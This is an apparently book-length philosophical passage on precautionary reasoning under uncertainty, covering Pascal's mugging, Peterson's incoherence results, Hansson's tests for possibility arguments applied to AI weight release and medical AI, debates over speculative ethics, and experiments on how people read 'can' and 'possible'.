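The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that we should believe in God even if we doubt that he exists, because we give up little by believing and might lose eternal happiness by not believing. The standard reply is that there are many possible gods. As Turner and Hartzell put Manson's argument, for all anyone knows God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe only to protect themselves. Belief might then bring about the catastrophe it was meant to avoid. Any precaution might likewise lead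 to a catastrophe of its own. A ban on a technology might deprive us of the one tool that could have stopped a later plague, so if the bare possibility of disaster is reason enough to reject the technology, it is also reason enough to reject the ban.

This is a very good objection to the catastrophe principle but a weaker one to rules that require evidence. There may be evidence that a chemical causes cancer and none that banning it would cause a plague. The difficulty is deciding how much evidence to require, which Turner and Hartzell call the threshold problem. A rule that requires too little is again open to Manson's objection, while one that requires too much no longer applies to the uncertain cases people wanted it for.

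A more flexible rule would let the threshold vary. The economist Alan Randall proposed a general form with adjustable levels for the strength of the evidence, the seriousness of the threat and the potency of the remedy. When the evidence and the threat both exceed their levels, the remedy should too. This has the same structure as the break-even calculation, where a larger loss or a cheaper remedy lowers the probability required. Randall's form doesn't supply the numbers, but critics can use it to identify which of the three levels they dispute.

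The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar objection to Manson's on more practical grounds. He considered a strong precautionary principle that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. Regulation carries such risks too, so the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating. Turner and Hartzell's example is genetically modified crops, which may harm the environment in the long run but may also feed people who are hungry now. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2024) raises the same question about AI, asking whether slowing down research would help prevent human extinction or delay great improvements in millions of lives.

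Randall replied that Sunstein had assumed both that any risk would trigger the principle and that the risks of acting and of not acting are usually about equal. Most official versions apply only to serious harm, and there is often far more evidence of such harm from acting than from not acting, or the reverse. The philosopher Daniel Steel added a consistency requirement that no version of the principle may recommend a precaution it also condemns. These replies save the principle, but only by requiring people to examine the dangers of the precaution as carefully as those of the technology.

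Sunstein thought that weaker versions had the opposite fault. If the principle is only that a lack of full proof is no excuse for inaction, he argued, everyone already agrees with it. But people have often used that excuse, as in the proof-seeking fallacy, so the weak version does rule something out, though it gives no guidance on which precaution to take.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that AI safety measures could make a catastrophe worse. They imagine a rock climber, certain to fall, who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a likely death. Similarly, if AI systems are growing steadily more powerful and are bound to fail at some point, a safety measure that postpones the first failure means a more powerful system will fail. By "failure" they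 mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.

This is more than a many-gods objection because it gives a mechanism, not just a bare possibility. Whether the argument works depends on how likely the safety measure is to prevent failure altogether. Suppose the first failure would do 10 units of damage without the measure and 100 with it. If the measure has a 50 per cent chance of preventing failure for good, the expected damage with it is 50, so we are better off without it. The measure is worthwhile only if that chance is above 90 per cent. But if postponing the failure only doubled the damage, a 50 per cent chance would be enough to break even.

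Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve fast enough, because every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or devices, and because near-perfect control is much harder than causing damage. They also consider the replies that we could limit the damage when a failure comes, like putting a net under the climber, and that people may learn from failures. They think all three replies face serious difficulties. The argument still needs an estimate of how much worse a later failure would be, and Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle about which assumption to give up.

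### Does precaution contradict itself?

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a decision rule, whatever the evidence. He proved that several precise versions of it conflict with other principles that most people accept.

The first version he considered has two parts. We should prefer whichever of two acts is less likely to have a fatal outcome, and we should be indifferent between them if the likelihoods are equal. Suppose two operations each kill 1 per cent of patients, but the first cures 90 per cent and leaves 9 per cent in pain, while the second cures 9 per cent and leaves 90 per cent in pain. Under this rule, the patient should be indifferent, but the first operation is obviously better. Stewart proves that the conflict remains under much weaker assumptions than Peterson's. He also notes that an advocate of precaution might give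 up the second part of the rule and use other considerations to choose between equally dangerous acts, which seems the sensible response.

Peterson's second result is harder to avoid. It uses a weaker rule, that we should reject an act that is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely. Suppose a patient can choose between these operations.

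| | Death | Lifelong pain | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation X | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| Operation Y | 3% | 1% | 96% |

Many patients would choose Y, but the rule forbids that choice if 3 per cent counts as sufficiently more likely than 1 per cent. Stewart shows that the rule leads to a contradiction if we accept even one such choice. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) also proves that precaution is difficult to combine with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

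Boyer-Kassem objected that Peterson had assumed that fatal and non-fatal outcomes can be measured on a common scale, which believers in precaution may deny. Stewart's proof doesn't need that assumption. It requires only the judgement that Y is an acceptable choice, which someone can make without saying how many years of pain equal a death. An advocate could still consistently refuse ever to accept a sufficiently greater risk of catastrophe for ordinary benefits, but few people live by that rule. Randall objected that Peterson tested the principle in conditions where we can list all the outcomes and compare their likelihoods, although its supporters designed it for cases where we can't.

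These results show that an absolute rule against extra catastrophic risk is incompatible with the view that such a risk is sometimes worth taking. They don't show that caution is irrational, because someone can weigh risks against benefits first and be cautious afterwards. Stewart suggests one such approach, in which the decision-maker starts with a range of probabilities instead of a single number and keeps every option that has the highest expected value for at least one probability in the range. The decision-maker then uses a cautious rule, such as maximin, to choose among the remaining options.

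This works well with the gain of 10 and the loss of 10,000. If the experts' estimates of disaster run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000, the whole range is below break-even, so we should act. If they run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the range includes the break-even probability. Acting and refraining both pass the first step, and under maximin we should then refrain.

But when all we know is that disaster is possible, its probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the first step may rule out neither option. The choice then depends entirely on maximin, so knowing less about a technology would make the case against it stronger. And if the precaution might also lead to a disaster just as bad, maximin gives no reason to prefer either option. The approach is useful only after someone has narrowed the range of probabilities.

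### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

If the possible loss is large enough, the break-even probability can be as close to zero as we like. Strangely, this means someone can overcome any doubt about a danger by describing a bigger one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in a short 2009 dialogue, *Pascal's Mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with much more than it is worth. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, so the mugger raises his offer, eventually claiming magical powers that can give Pascal a vast number of extra days of happy life. Suppose Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and thinks the mugger has a 1 in a trillion chance of keeping his promise. An offer of ten trillion happy days is then worth ten days on average, so Pascal should hand over the wallet.

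Pascal could reply that bigger promises are less believable. If an offer that is ten times larger is also ten times less likely to be honest, its expected value stays the same and the mugger gains nothing by raising it. That is a reasonable reply to a mugger, but the expected value rule doesn't guarantee that the probability will always fall fast enough to offset the larger promise. The same problem can arise with technology, where an activist may say that a disaster would prevent the births of quadrillions of future people, and an enthusiast may say the same of delay.

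One solution, which Bradley Monton defended in 2019, is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. This gives us a reason to refuse the mugger, and it resembles what people do when they cross a road without thinking about meteorites. But small risks can add up. A company that takes a 1-in-a-million risk of disaster a million times has about a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one, even though it might have ignored the risk each time. It could also divide one disaster into a thousand varieties, each improbable enough to ignore. Petra Kosonen has shown that people who ignore small probabilities can be caught in a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together are certain to leave them worse off.

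Hayden Wilkinson defended the opposite view, known as *fanaticism*, in 2022. He argued that a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous good can be better than a modest good that is certain. One argument for it starts with a small trade. Suppose you are sure of one good year of life, and someone offers you a 99.9 per cent chance of ten good years instead. That looks like an improvement, and so does each further trade that multiplies the years by ten and lowers your chance by the same proportion. After 10,000 trades, your chance of getting anything is about 1 in 22,000, and the prize is unimaginably large. If every trade was an improvement, it seems that the final gamble must be better than the year you started with.

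Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that every response to this problem has a serious drawback. If we accept all the trades, we give up something certain for an almost hopeless gamble, which they call reckless. If we refuse at some point, we turn down any gain, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in probability, which they call timid. If we say that each trade is an improvement but the whole series isn't, "better than" no longer works as we expect, because A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

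Philosophers do not agree on how much weight to give tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes, so a policy that depends on a 1-in-a-trillion chance of a vast disaster, or of paradise, has a very uncertain justification. The dispute matters much less when the probability is around 1 in 1,000, because people on all sides of it routinely guard against dangers that likely.

### How low the bar should be

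The philosopher Huw Price thinks that the dangers people warn about from AI belong among the ordinary risks that deserve attention. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he criticizes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and deal with the harms that AI causes today. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it.

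Price borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. In each case, who has to prove what depends on which mistake is more serious. Price concludes that anyone who sets aside a warning of human extinction must meet an exceptionally high standard of proof, and that *Nature*'s editors had not met it.

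Price's historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the rubber seals in its booster rockets had warned that the seals might fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price admits the comparison is imperfect, because those engineers knew the seals at first hand and nobody has yet built the kind of AI that worries him.

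Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. In a world of eight billion people, a 1-in-10-million chance of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths. If we count only people alive now, an AI system that would save more than 800 lives could justify that risk, so Price's limit is stricter than expected value requires. If we also count people who might live in the future, the limit could be too lenient. The aviation rate gives a sense of how cautious people already are, but we can't use it to determine the right level of caution for AI.

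Price's argument is much more persuasive as a case for investigating a danger than for banning a technology. Taking the warnings seriously would have required very little of *Nature*, so even a small probability of disaster would have justified it. A permanent halt to AI research might prevent the development of medicines that would have saved millions of lives, so it would need a correspondingly higher probability to justify it. Hopeful claims deserve the same treatment. If a small probability is enough to justify investigating a possible extinction, it is also enough to justify investigating a possible cure for cancer, though neither would justify unlimited spending.

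Price considers the objection that his principle would let anyone block anything by claiming that it might cause a big enough disaster. He agrees that the worry is reasonable, and says that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of the people who give the warning. But he thinks the worry hardly applies to AI, because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

This is a good reply as long as we have some reason to trust those people, since a mugger can also claim that disaster is very likely. (Whether anyone can forecast such an event reliably is a separate question.) But we don't need to trust them much. Suppose some experts put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent. If you give them only a 1-in-20 chance of being right, and assume there is no danger otherwise, your own probability should be 0.5 per cent, or 1 in 200. That is far too high to dismiss as a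 mugging, and high enough to justify many precautions.

Even when a disaster has a non-negligible chance of happening, a precaution may have only a tiny chance of preventing it. Suppose a town council refuses permission for one data centre in order to prevent human extinction. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 200, and the chance that this refusal would prevent it is 1 in a billion, the chance that the refusal saves humanity is 1 in 200 billion. The council is then in much the same position as Pascal in the alley.

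## Tests for sorting possibility arguments

People can think up possible disasters and cures without limit, so they have to decide which ones are worth weighing against each other. Hansson proposed two tests for discarding those that give no guidance, both adapted from replies that people already make in ordinary arguments.

| | Reply to an argument against A | Reply to an argument for A |
|---|---|---|
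| Original argument | A can lead to a harm, B | A can lead to a benefit, B |
| Test of alternative effects | A can, no less plausibly, lead to a benefit that matters at least as much as B | A can, no less plausibly, lead to a harm that matters at least as much as B |
| Test of alternative causes | Without A, the same harm or an equally serious one is no less plausible | Without A, the same benefit or an equally valuable one is no less plausible |

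If the reply is true, the original argument fails the test.

### The test of alternative effects

Opponents of nanotechnology may warn that it could lead to brain implants that control people's behaviour. The same research could lead to implants that let disabled people move and feel again. Anyone who takes the harm seriously because it is possible should take the benefit seriously for the same reason.

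Hansson gives a longer example about insect-sized flying robots. A critic argues against nanotechnology because armies could use such robots to attack. A defender replies that armies could equally use them to gather intelligence, and that countries with reliable intelligence about each other are less likely to go to war. The critic adds that terrorists could use the robots too, and the defender answers that robot spies would make it much harder for terrorists to hide.

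Hansson admits that the link between intelligence and peace is controversial, but notes that the critic also relies on a controversial assumption, that better weapons make war more likely or more destructive. He doesn't say who wins the argument. The test is useful here because it makes both people state assumptions that historians or political scientists can then examine.

A successful reply usually defeats an argument without showing that the opposite course is right. In Hansson's scheme, the reply to an argument against A ends with "Thus, A should be realized". A footnote corrects this by noting that if the possible benefit is only as important as the possible harm, the reply defeats the argument against A but doesn't show that anyone should do A. In the robot example, the defender may have shown that the possibility of attack is no reason to stop the research. To show that the research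 should go ahead, the defender needs another reason, such as a use for the robots in finding earthquake survivors. Likewise, a sceptic who answers a promised cure with an equally plausible disaster may defeat the argument for a technology without showing that it should be stopped.

### The test of alternative causes

Some critics feared a "nano divide", in which people with access to nanotechnology would pull further ahead of those without it. Hansson thinks this argument probably fails the test of alternative causes. The world already has large divides in sanitation, food technology, medicine and computing, and almost any useful new technology is likely to add another, including whatever governments would fund instead of nanotechnology. The divide may be a good reason to share new technologies more fairly, but it isn't a reason to single out nanotechnology.

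Hansson's example of a hopeful possibility is cheap desalination, which some supporters of nanotechnology gave as a reason to fund the field. Nobody knew whether nanotechnology, biotechnology or something else was most likely to make desalination cheap, or whether anything would. The prospect could therefore support scientific research in general, but not nanotechnology in particular. It could support nanotechnology if there were a credible outline of how nanotechnology would make desalination cheap, because supporters could then explain why it was more likely than other technologies to succeed.

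People can easily misuse this test by replying that "it could happen anyway". Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10 per cent without a technology and 13 per cent with it. Someone with only a rough sense of the danger may call the disaster equally plausible either way and miss the three percentage points that the technology adds. Pointing to other causes doesn't show how much difference the technology makes, which is the relevant question.

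### Two AI claims in five steps

In 2011 Hansson made the tests part of a longer procedure for assessing mere possibility arguments:

1. Search for possibilities that point in different directions.
2. Use science to make the arguments more specific or to refute them.
3. Apply the two tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are. Signs of seriousness are novelty, a lack of limits in space and time, and interference with complex systems.
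5. Use *hypothetical retrospection*, which means imagining how the decision will look later under each way things might turn out, and choosing one that will be defensible in all of them.

Two claims about AI show how this works. The first is that releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, could help someone make a biological weapon. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass on copies, so a developer who publishes them can't take them back. The second claim is that faster AI could cure major diseases, so governments should remove the limits on it.

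**Searching in several directions.** Published weights could also help biologists in poor countries develop vaccines, or let outside researchers find flaws the developer missed. They could help fraudsters too, which is another reason against release. Faster AI could help someone design a disease as well as cure one, and a rushed treatment could injure patients and turn the public against medical AI. The person making the original claim may not think of these possibilities, so it makes sense to ask someone who disagrees to look for some of them.

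**Scientific evaluation.** This step is sometimes enough to settle a possibility argument. In 1969, some people feared that "polywater", a supposed form of water, would turn all natural water into more of itself and destroy life on Earth. Chemists found its alleged properties highly implausible, and researchers soon showed that it didn't exist.

The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism is a harder case, because nobody can prove that the vaccine has never contributed to autism in any child. But Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), notes that studies have found no difference in autism rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and that nobody has found a plausible way for the vaccine to cause autism. It is also possible, in the same sense, that riding a merry-go-round causes autism or that the vaccine protects against it. He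 concludes that we already have enough reason to ignore the possible link between the vaccine and autism in practice.

Betz's *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* distinguishes three kinds of possibility that are useful for recording the results: those shown to be consistent with present knowledge, those refuted, and those merely stated. Polywater is a refuted possibility. A simulated disaster doesn't automatically count as consistent with present knowledge because, as Betz notes, treating a model of a complex system as a guide to what that system can do requires a substantial assumption.

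The class of merely stated possibilities is very broad. On a strict reading, it includes both a danger that somebody thought of this morning and the remaining possibility that the vaccine causes autism in some rare child, an effect researchers have looked for carefully. A useful list would therefore also record how hard people have tried to confirm or refute each possibility.

Both AI claims are too vague to evaluate. A biology textbook also "could help someone" make a weapon, so anyone making the claim about model weights needs to specify whom the model would help, with which task, and compared with what other sources. A more specific version, which testers can at least partly measure, is that the model would let people with a biology degree complete a dangerous laboratory step they would otherwise fail.

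The claim about cures needs to specify which diseases and which limits. Suppose a new drug takes three years to discover and nine to test and approve. If faster AI cuts discovery to one year, patients get the drug after ten years instead of twelve. Removing a limit on computing power might help with this. But if the limits include the requirement to test drugs on patients, removing them would remove the main way of finding out whether a cure works.

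**Applying the tests.** A technology that could help someone make a biological weapon could also help someone develop a vaccine. There are many more biologists who want to prevent disease than people who want to spread it, so help with vaccines may well be the more plausible effect. It may still be the less important one, since a single engineered pandemic could kill more people than a somewhat faster vaccine programme would save.

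We should also test the reply. If vaccine researchers could use the model just as well through the developer's servers, where the developer can refuse dangerous requests, they would get the benefit without the weights being published. The benefit would then fail the test of alternative causes and could not offset the danger of release. The reply is stronger if the researchers can't afford access or need to modify the model in ways the developer doesn't allow.

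The danger may fail the same test. Withholding this model may achieve little if anyone can already download another that is equally good at the dangerous task. If this would be the first such model, the danger is specific to the release. The result can change within months as other developers publish their models, so a company can't simply reuse last year's assessment.

Faster AI might help someone create a new disease instead of a cure. If the same understanding of biology is useful for both, and nobody can say which is more plausible, the mere possibility of a cure is no reason to remove the limits. A cure might also come with the limits in place, through ordinary research or through specialised systems they don't cover.

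Limits on AI might delay a cure even if they don't prevent it, and a five-year delay in curing a disease that kills 100,000 people a year would mean up to 500,000 more deaths. Supporters of faster AI can therefore restate their claim as "these limits will delay a cure". This is a much better argument, but they now have to show which limit causes the delay and roughly how long it would last.

**Judging seriousness.** The danger described in the weights claim has all the signs of being serious. An engineered disease could be new to human immune systems and spread across the world, and nobody can take back published weights. An outbreak would also disrupt complex systems such as hospitals and the food supply.

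These signs are less helpful for comparing harms with benefits. A cure can also last indefinitely and reach every country, so a lack of limits in space and time can make a possible benefit more important. Novelty and interference with complex systems are mainly reasons to expect surprises, which justifies extra care when a system already works well and most unplanned changes would make it worse. But neither is evidence that a particular harm will occur, and a familiar product such as a cigarette can be far more dangerous than a novel one.

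**Looking back from the future.** Finally, the decision-maker imagines each outcome and asks whether the decision was defensible given what people could have known at the time. For the weights claim, three possible decisions compare as follows.

| Decision | If the weights turn out to help an attacker | If they turn out not to |
|---|---|---|
| Publish without testing | Indefensible, because nobody checked | Lucky, but no easier to defend |
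| Publish after thorough tests find little added danger | Defensible, despite the terrible outcome | Defensible |
| Withhold permanently without testing | Right, but by luck | Hard to defend, because researchers lost a useful tool over a danger that nobody examined |

This favours testing first, a conclusion that neither "it could help terrorists" nor "it could help vaccine research" supports alone. If the tests find a substantial danger, withholding the weights becomes the defensible choice. For the claim about cures, a government could remove the limits that demonstrably delay medical research and keep those that restrict dangerous capabilities. It could defend that choice to patients if a cure came late, and to everyone else if somebody misused an AI system.

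A decision that was defensible at first can stop being so. In the early 1980s, many countries permanently barred men who have sex with men from donating blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Better blood tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, although a shorter waiting period still protected against very recent infections. Hansson reports that many countries nevertheless kept the lifetime ban, which made donors scarcer without adding protection. Biologists handled recombinant DNA better. They paused some experiments in July 1974 and lifted the pause the following February, after agreeing on safeguards. A limit on AI should likewise have a review date.

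A weakness of hypothetical retrospection is that people judge decisions harshly once they have seen the damage. After a pandemic, the public might not accept any defence of the company that published the weights, however good its tests were. The people who died because a treatment came too late would be harder to identify, and few people would blame a particular regulator for their deaths. A decision-maker who tries to avoid blame will therefore be more cautious than one who tries to act defensibly.

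### Does "not less plausible" bring probability back?

The tests are supposed to work without probabilities, yet they require comparing how plausible two effects are. Hansson anticipated the objection that this lets probability in "through the backdoor". He counts one effect as "not less plausible" than another if it is at least as plausible or if nobody can tell which is more plausible. The condition is meant to stop people from arguing about bare possibilities when they have better information. For example, if toxicologists know that a drug carrier is much more likely to damage the liver than to strengthen it, nobody can dismiss the danger by citing the possible benefit.

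This answer partly succeeds. People can compare likelihoods without numbers, for example by saying that rain tomorrow is more likely in Bergen than in Cairo. The tests therefore require less than a risk analysis does, but they still require some judgement of likelihood whenever there is a basis for one. Otherwise, the result depends on ignorance. Someone who knows no toxicology can't tell which effect on the liver is more plausible, so for them almost any invented benefit would defeat the warning. The people comparing the possibilities should therefore include those who know most about the subject.

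The tests can also miss good replies, because they treat plausibility and importance separately. Suppose a technology has a 2 per cent chance of causing a harm of 100 and a 1 per cent chance of producing a benefit of 1,000. The benefit is less plausible than the harm, so it doesn't defeat the argument under the test of alternative effects. But the expected benefit is 10 and the expected harm is only 2. We need at least rough probabilities to see that the benefit outweighs the harm.

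Betz calls symmetry arguments of this kind "weak and preliminary" in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, because more elaborate considerations will make them obsolete. He suggests we might think of them as rules of thumb for building better arguments piece by piece. The AI examples support this view. The tests didn't settle whether to publish the weights, but they led to more specific questions about what researchers could do through the developer's servers and what other models were already available. Once people answer those questions, they no longer need to argue from bare possibilities.

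### When opposite possibilities cancel

When there are possibilities on both sides, the test of alternative effects justifies concluding that they cancel out in some cases but not in others. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) explains why.

Helping an old lady across the road delays both of you and slightly delays many of the people you meet, which changes who meets whom and even which children they conceive. One of those children might have a descendant who becomes a murderous dictator. So the long-run consequences of your small favour could be much larger than the favour itself, and you can't predict them.

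Greaves argues that all the unforeseen good and bad effects will almost certainly not add up to roughly zero. If you toss a coin and take one step forward for heads and one back for tails, you will on average be about 8 steps from where you started after 100 tosses, and about 80 steps after 10,000. Random effects partly offset each other, but their total still tends to move further from zero as more accumulate.

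The effects can still cancel out when you make a decision. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator, there is a matching story in which walking past her does. You have no more reason to believe one than the other, so you should give them equal probability. They then add nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and walking past, and you can decide based on the effects you can foresee. The same reasoning supports Hansson's view that we can usually ignore the possibility that an action will somehow start a war.

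The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. These probabilities can depend on how people list the possibilities, as with extinction, stagnation and prosperity, but Greaves thinks that in simple cases, like that of the old lady, this is much less of a problem than critics suppose.

In what Greaves calls *complex* cases, there are real reasons on each side and the principle doesn't apply. Publishing a model's weights is plausibly such a case. There is some reason to think it would help attackers, because they could remove the safeguards, and some reason to think it would help defenders, because more researchers could study the model. These are different mechanisms that need separate evidence.

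One way to test whether two sides cancel is to add a small bonus to one of them. If the unforeseeable effects of helping the old lady cancel, the small good of getting her across the road decides the matter. But suppose a company said its reasons for and against publishing the weights were evenly balanced, and then discovered that publishing would save £1,000 in storage costs. Hardly anyone would think the saving settled the question. The company had found only that it couldn't say which effects were larger, not that they cancelled.

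An orthodox Bayesian would reply that the company should still make its best estimate of every effect and choose the option with the higher expected value, even if the margin is small. Greaves accepts that this may be right. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* instead argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that our ignorance is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. If so, even the case of the old lady needs a better defence. On any of these views, a policymaker can't discard evidence just because it conflicts.

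### The dispute over speculative ethics

Some philosophers think that ethicists spend too much time on remote possibilities. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) made this complaint about writing on nanotechnology and human enhancement. He argued that it often starts with an "if" about a merely possible technology and moves to a "then" that treats the technology as inevitable and in need of an immediate response.

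His clearest example concerns immortality. It is reasonable to say that if we could ever stop people from ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. It doesn't follow that anyone who doubts today's research into ageing is an accomplice to murder, because the first claim applies only if the treatment exists, and it may never exist.

Extrapolation can hide the same slide. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. Their speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or five letters, about four years later. According to the minutes, "a similar rate of progress" might bring the devices to the speed of natural speech by 2020. But two measurements can't show which pattern of growth to project. Adding the same amount each year gives about 22 letters a minute in 2020, while multiplying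 by twenty every four years gives nearly 180,000. The speed of natural speech lies between these figures, so forecasting it required a further reason.

Nordmann also argued that ethical concern is a scarce resource and that ethicists were wasting it on futures nobody had reason to believe in. He contrasted this with global warming, where people first made sure the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it.

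The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that avoiding speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. In her view, ethicists should ask which work would do the most good, rather than concentrate on whatever is current or most likely. Preparing for a very unlikely event can be worthwhile if the event would be bad enough. One of her examples was the fear that a particle collider would destroy the Earth, which physicists have since addressed in a safety review.

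Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, answered that speculation takes attention away from other issues. While ethicists discussed machines that could read thoughts, they had paid little attention to deep-brain stimulation, which helps people with Parkinson's disease but can also alter their moods and even their personalities. Nordmann and Rip also observed that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to ask for ethical discussion of it, and that such discussion made the technology seem more credible. Ethicists' warnings about a product that doesn't exist may therefore help promote it. Nordmann and Rip called for "reality checks" on both promises and concerns.

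These positions differ less than they seem to. Anyone who wants to do the most good has to consider what other work they could do, so Roache can accept the point about opportunity costs. The remaining disagreement is about particular topics, and it depends partly on whether thinking about a technology early would achieve anything.

Maslen (2015), in *Speculating about technology in ethics*, concludes that idealised technologies can yield theoretical knowledge but not practical recommendations. For example, philosophers sometimes imagine a perfectly safe pill that cures tiredness and ask whether surgeons should have to take it. We can learn something about a surgeon's duties this way, but not what a medical college should say about modafinil, a real drug for wakefulness that has side effects and works differently in different people. Rueda (2023), in *The ethics of doing human enhancement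 ethics*, draws a related distinction between speculative ethics, which starts from "what if" and doesn't try to predict, and anticipatory ethics, which combines ethical analysis with systematic study of how a technology may develop. Rueda thinks that both are useful but that anticipatory ethics may be better for practical questions.

By 2020 Hansson had largely sided with the critics of speculation, at least in neuroethics, the branch of ethics concerned with the brain. He accepted that unrealistic examples have a place in basic moral theory, but only if we assume that moral principles should hold even in extreme circumstances. In applied ethics he thought such examples were "positively harmful" whenever they drew attention away from urgent problems, and he concluded that they had far too large a role in neuroethics.

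His discussion of brain implants shows how he would separate the two kinds of topic. He gave little weight to the fear that implants might read whole minds, because nobody seemed to have proposed a credible way to connect a machine to more than a tiny part of the brain's activity without damaging the brain. He took personality changes much more seriously. They seem to be rare with current deep-brain stimulation, but doctors already know them as side effects of comparable operations to remove brain tumours and treat aneurysms, so there is good reason to watch for them when surgeons stimulate new parts of the brain.

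Such judgements depend on what people find credible at the time, and they can be wrong. One argument that Nordmann attacked in 2007 was about AI. Nick Bostrom had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rested on a big assumption that could well be false, so it was important to consider the alternative. Nordmann compared this to the creationist tactic of demanding that evolutionary biologists provide absolute proof. He was right that we can't infer a likelihood from our inability to rule something out. But Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility, which takes little effort. Eighteen years later, Geoffrey Hinton was among those calling for a ban on developing AI far beyond human level. That doesn't show that such AI will arrive by 2050, but an ethicist who started work on the question in 2007 would not have wasted their time.

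## Experiments on how people understand "can" and "possible"

Nordmann complained that writers go from saying what a technology might do to saying what it will do. Readers may make the same leap on their own. Psychologists have found that speakers tend to use "can" for extreme outcomes, which are often unlikely, while listeners tend to take it to mean something fairly probable. A speaker can therefore honestly describe a mere possibility and still lead the listener to expect it.

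### Batteries that "can" last 3.5 hours

In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) reported five experiments on the words "can" and "will". In four, they showed people how a product feature varied and asked for natural sentences containing "can" or "will". For example, the batteries in one brand of laptop lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. People typically said that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours, but that it *can* last 3.5. They often added "at least" or "about" to sentences with "will", and "up to" to sentences with "can". The pattern was the same for good and bad outcomes.

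In the fifth experiment, people usually took "will" to mean that an outcome was probable, and only sometimes that it was certain. They took "can" to mean that an outcome was possible, but they still thought the outcomes described with "can" were probable. Teigen and Filkuková warn of a "communication paradox", because speakers mostly use "can" for outcomes so extreme that they are unlikely.

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a river will rise by two metres this winter, and a flood barrier is worth its cost only if the chance is above 20 per cent. She truthfully tells the mayor that the river can rise by two metres. If he takes this to mean an even chance, he will build a barrier he would have rejected if she had given him the number. A drug company can mislead patients in the same way by saying its drug can double survival time, when only one patient in twenty lives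 that long.

Teigen, Filkuková and Hohle (2018), in *It can become 5 °C warmer*, later found the same pattern in five experiments that showed people projections of global warming and sea-level rise. People used "can" for the highest values, whatever their probability, and still believed these outcomes had a substantial chance of happening. This was true in both Norwegian and English, and "could", "may" and "possible" had similar effects.

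Speakers don't always choose the highest value. In an experiment from Teigen, Juanchich and Filkuková (2014), *Verbal Probabilities*, people were more likely to mention the highest possible rent when talking to someone who wanted to let a flat, and the lowest when talking to someone who wanted to rent one. An enthusiast and a critic could likewise describe opposite ends of the same range of forecasts for a technology, and both would be truthfully saying what "can" happen. In another experiment, people who had to infer the range of outcomes from a speaker's statement were partly aware that speakers tend to pick values from the top, so listeners make some allowance for this.

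### How likely is a "possible" rise in sea level?

In *How much will the sea level rise?*, Juanchich and Sirota (2017) showed Americans recruited online a graph of projected sea-level rises by 2100. The middle value, 14 inches, was the most common, and the lowest and highest, 10 and 18 inches, each appeared in a tenth of the projections. In one experiment, 98 people filled in the missing number in one of three versions of a sentence and then judged how likely that rise was.

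| Sentence to complete | Chose an extreme value | Average share of projections showing the chosen rise | Average judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is possible that the sea will rise … inches" | 47% | 25% | 58% |
| The same, with "a probability between 33% and 66%" instead of "possible" | 18% | 32% | 54% |
| The same, with both | 3% | 37% | 55% |

When the sentence contained only the word "possible", almost half of the participants chose a value at the edge of the graph or beyond it, usually a high one. Including the numbers with the word almost eliminated these choices. But the probability participants gave hardly changed, and in every group it was well above the share of projections. People's beliefs about climate change didn't predict whether they chose extreme values, so these choices weren't simply exaggeration by worried people.

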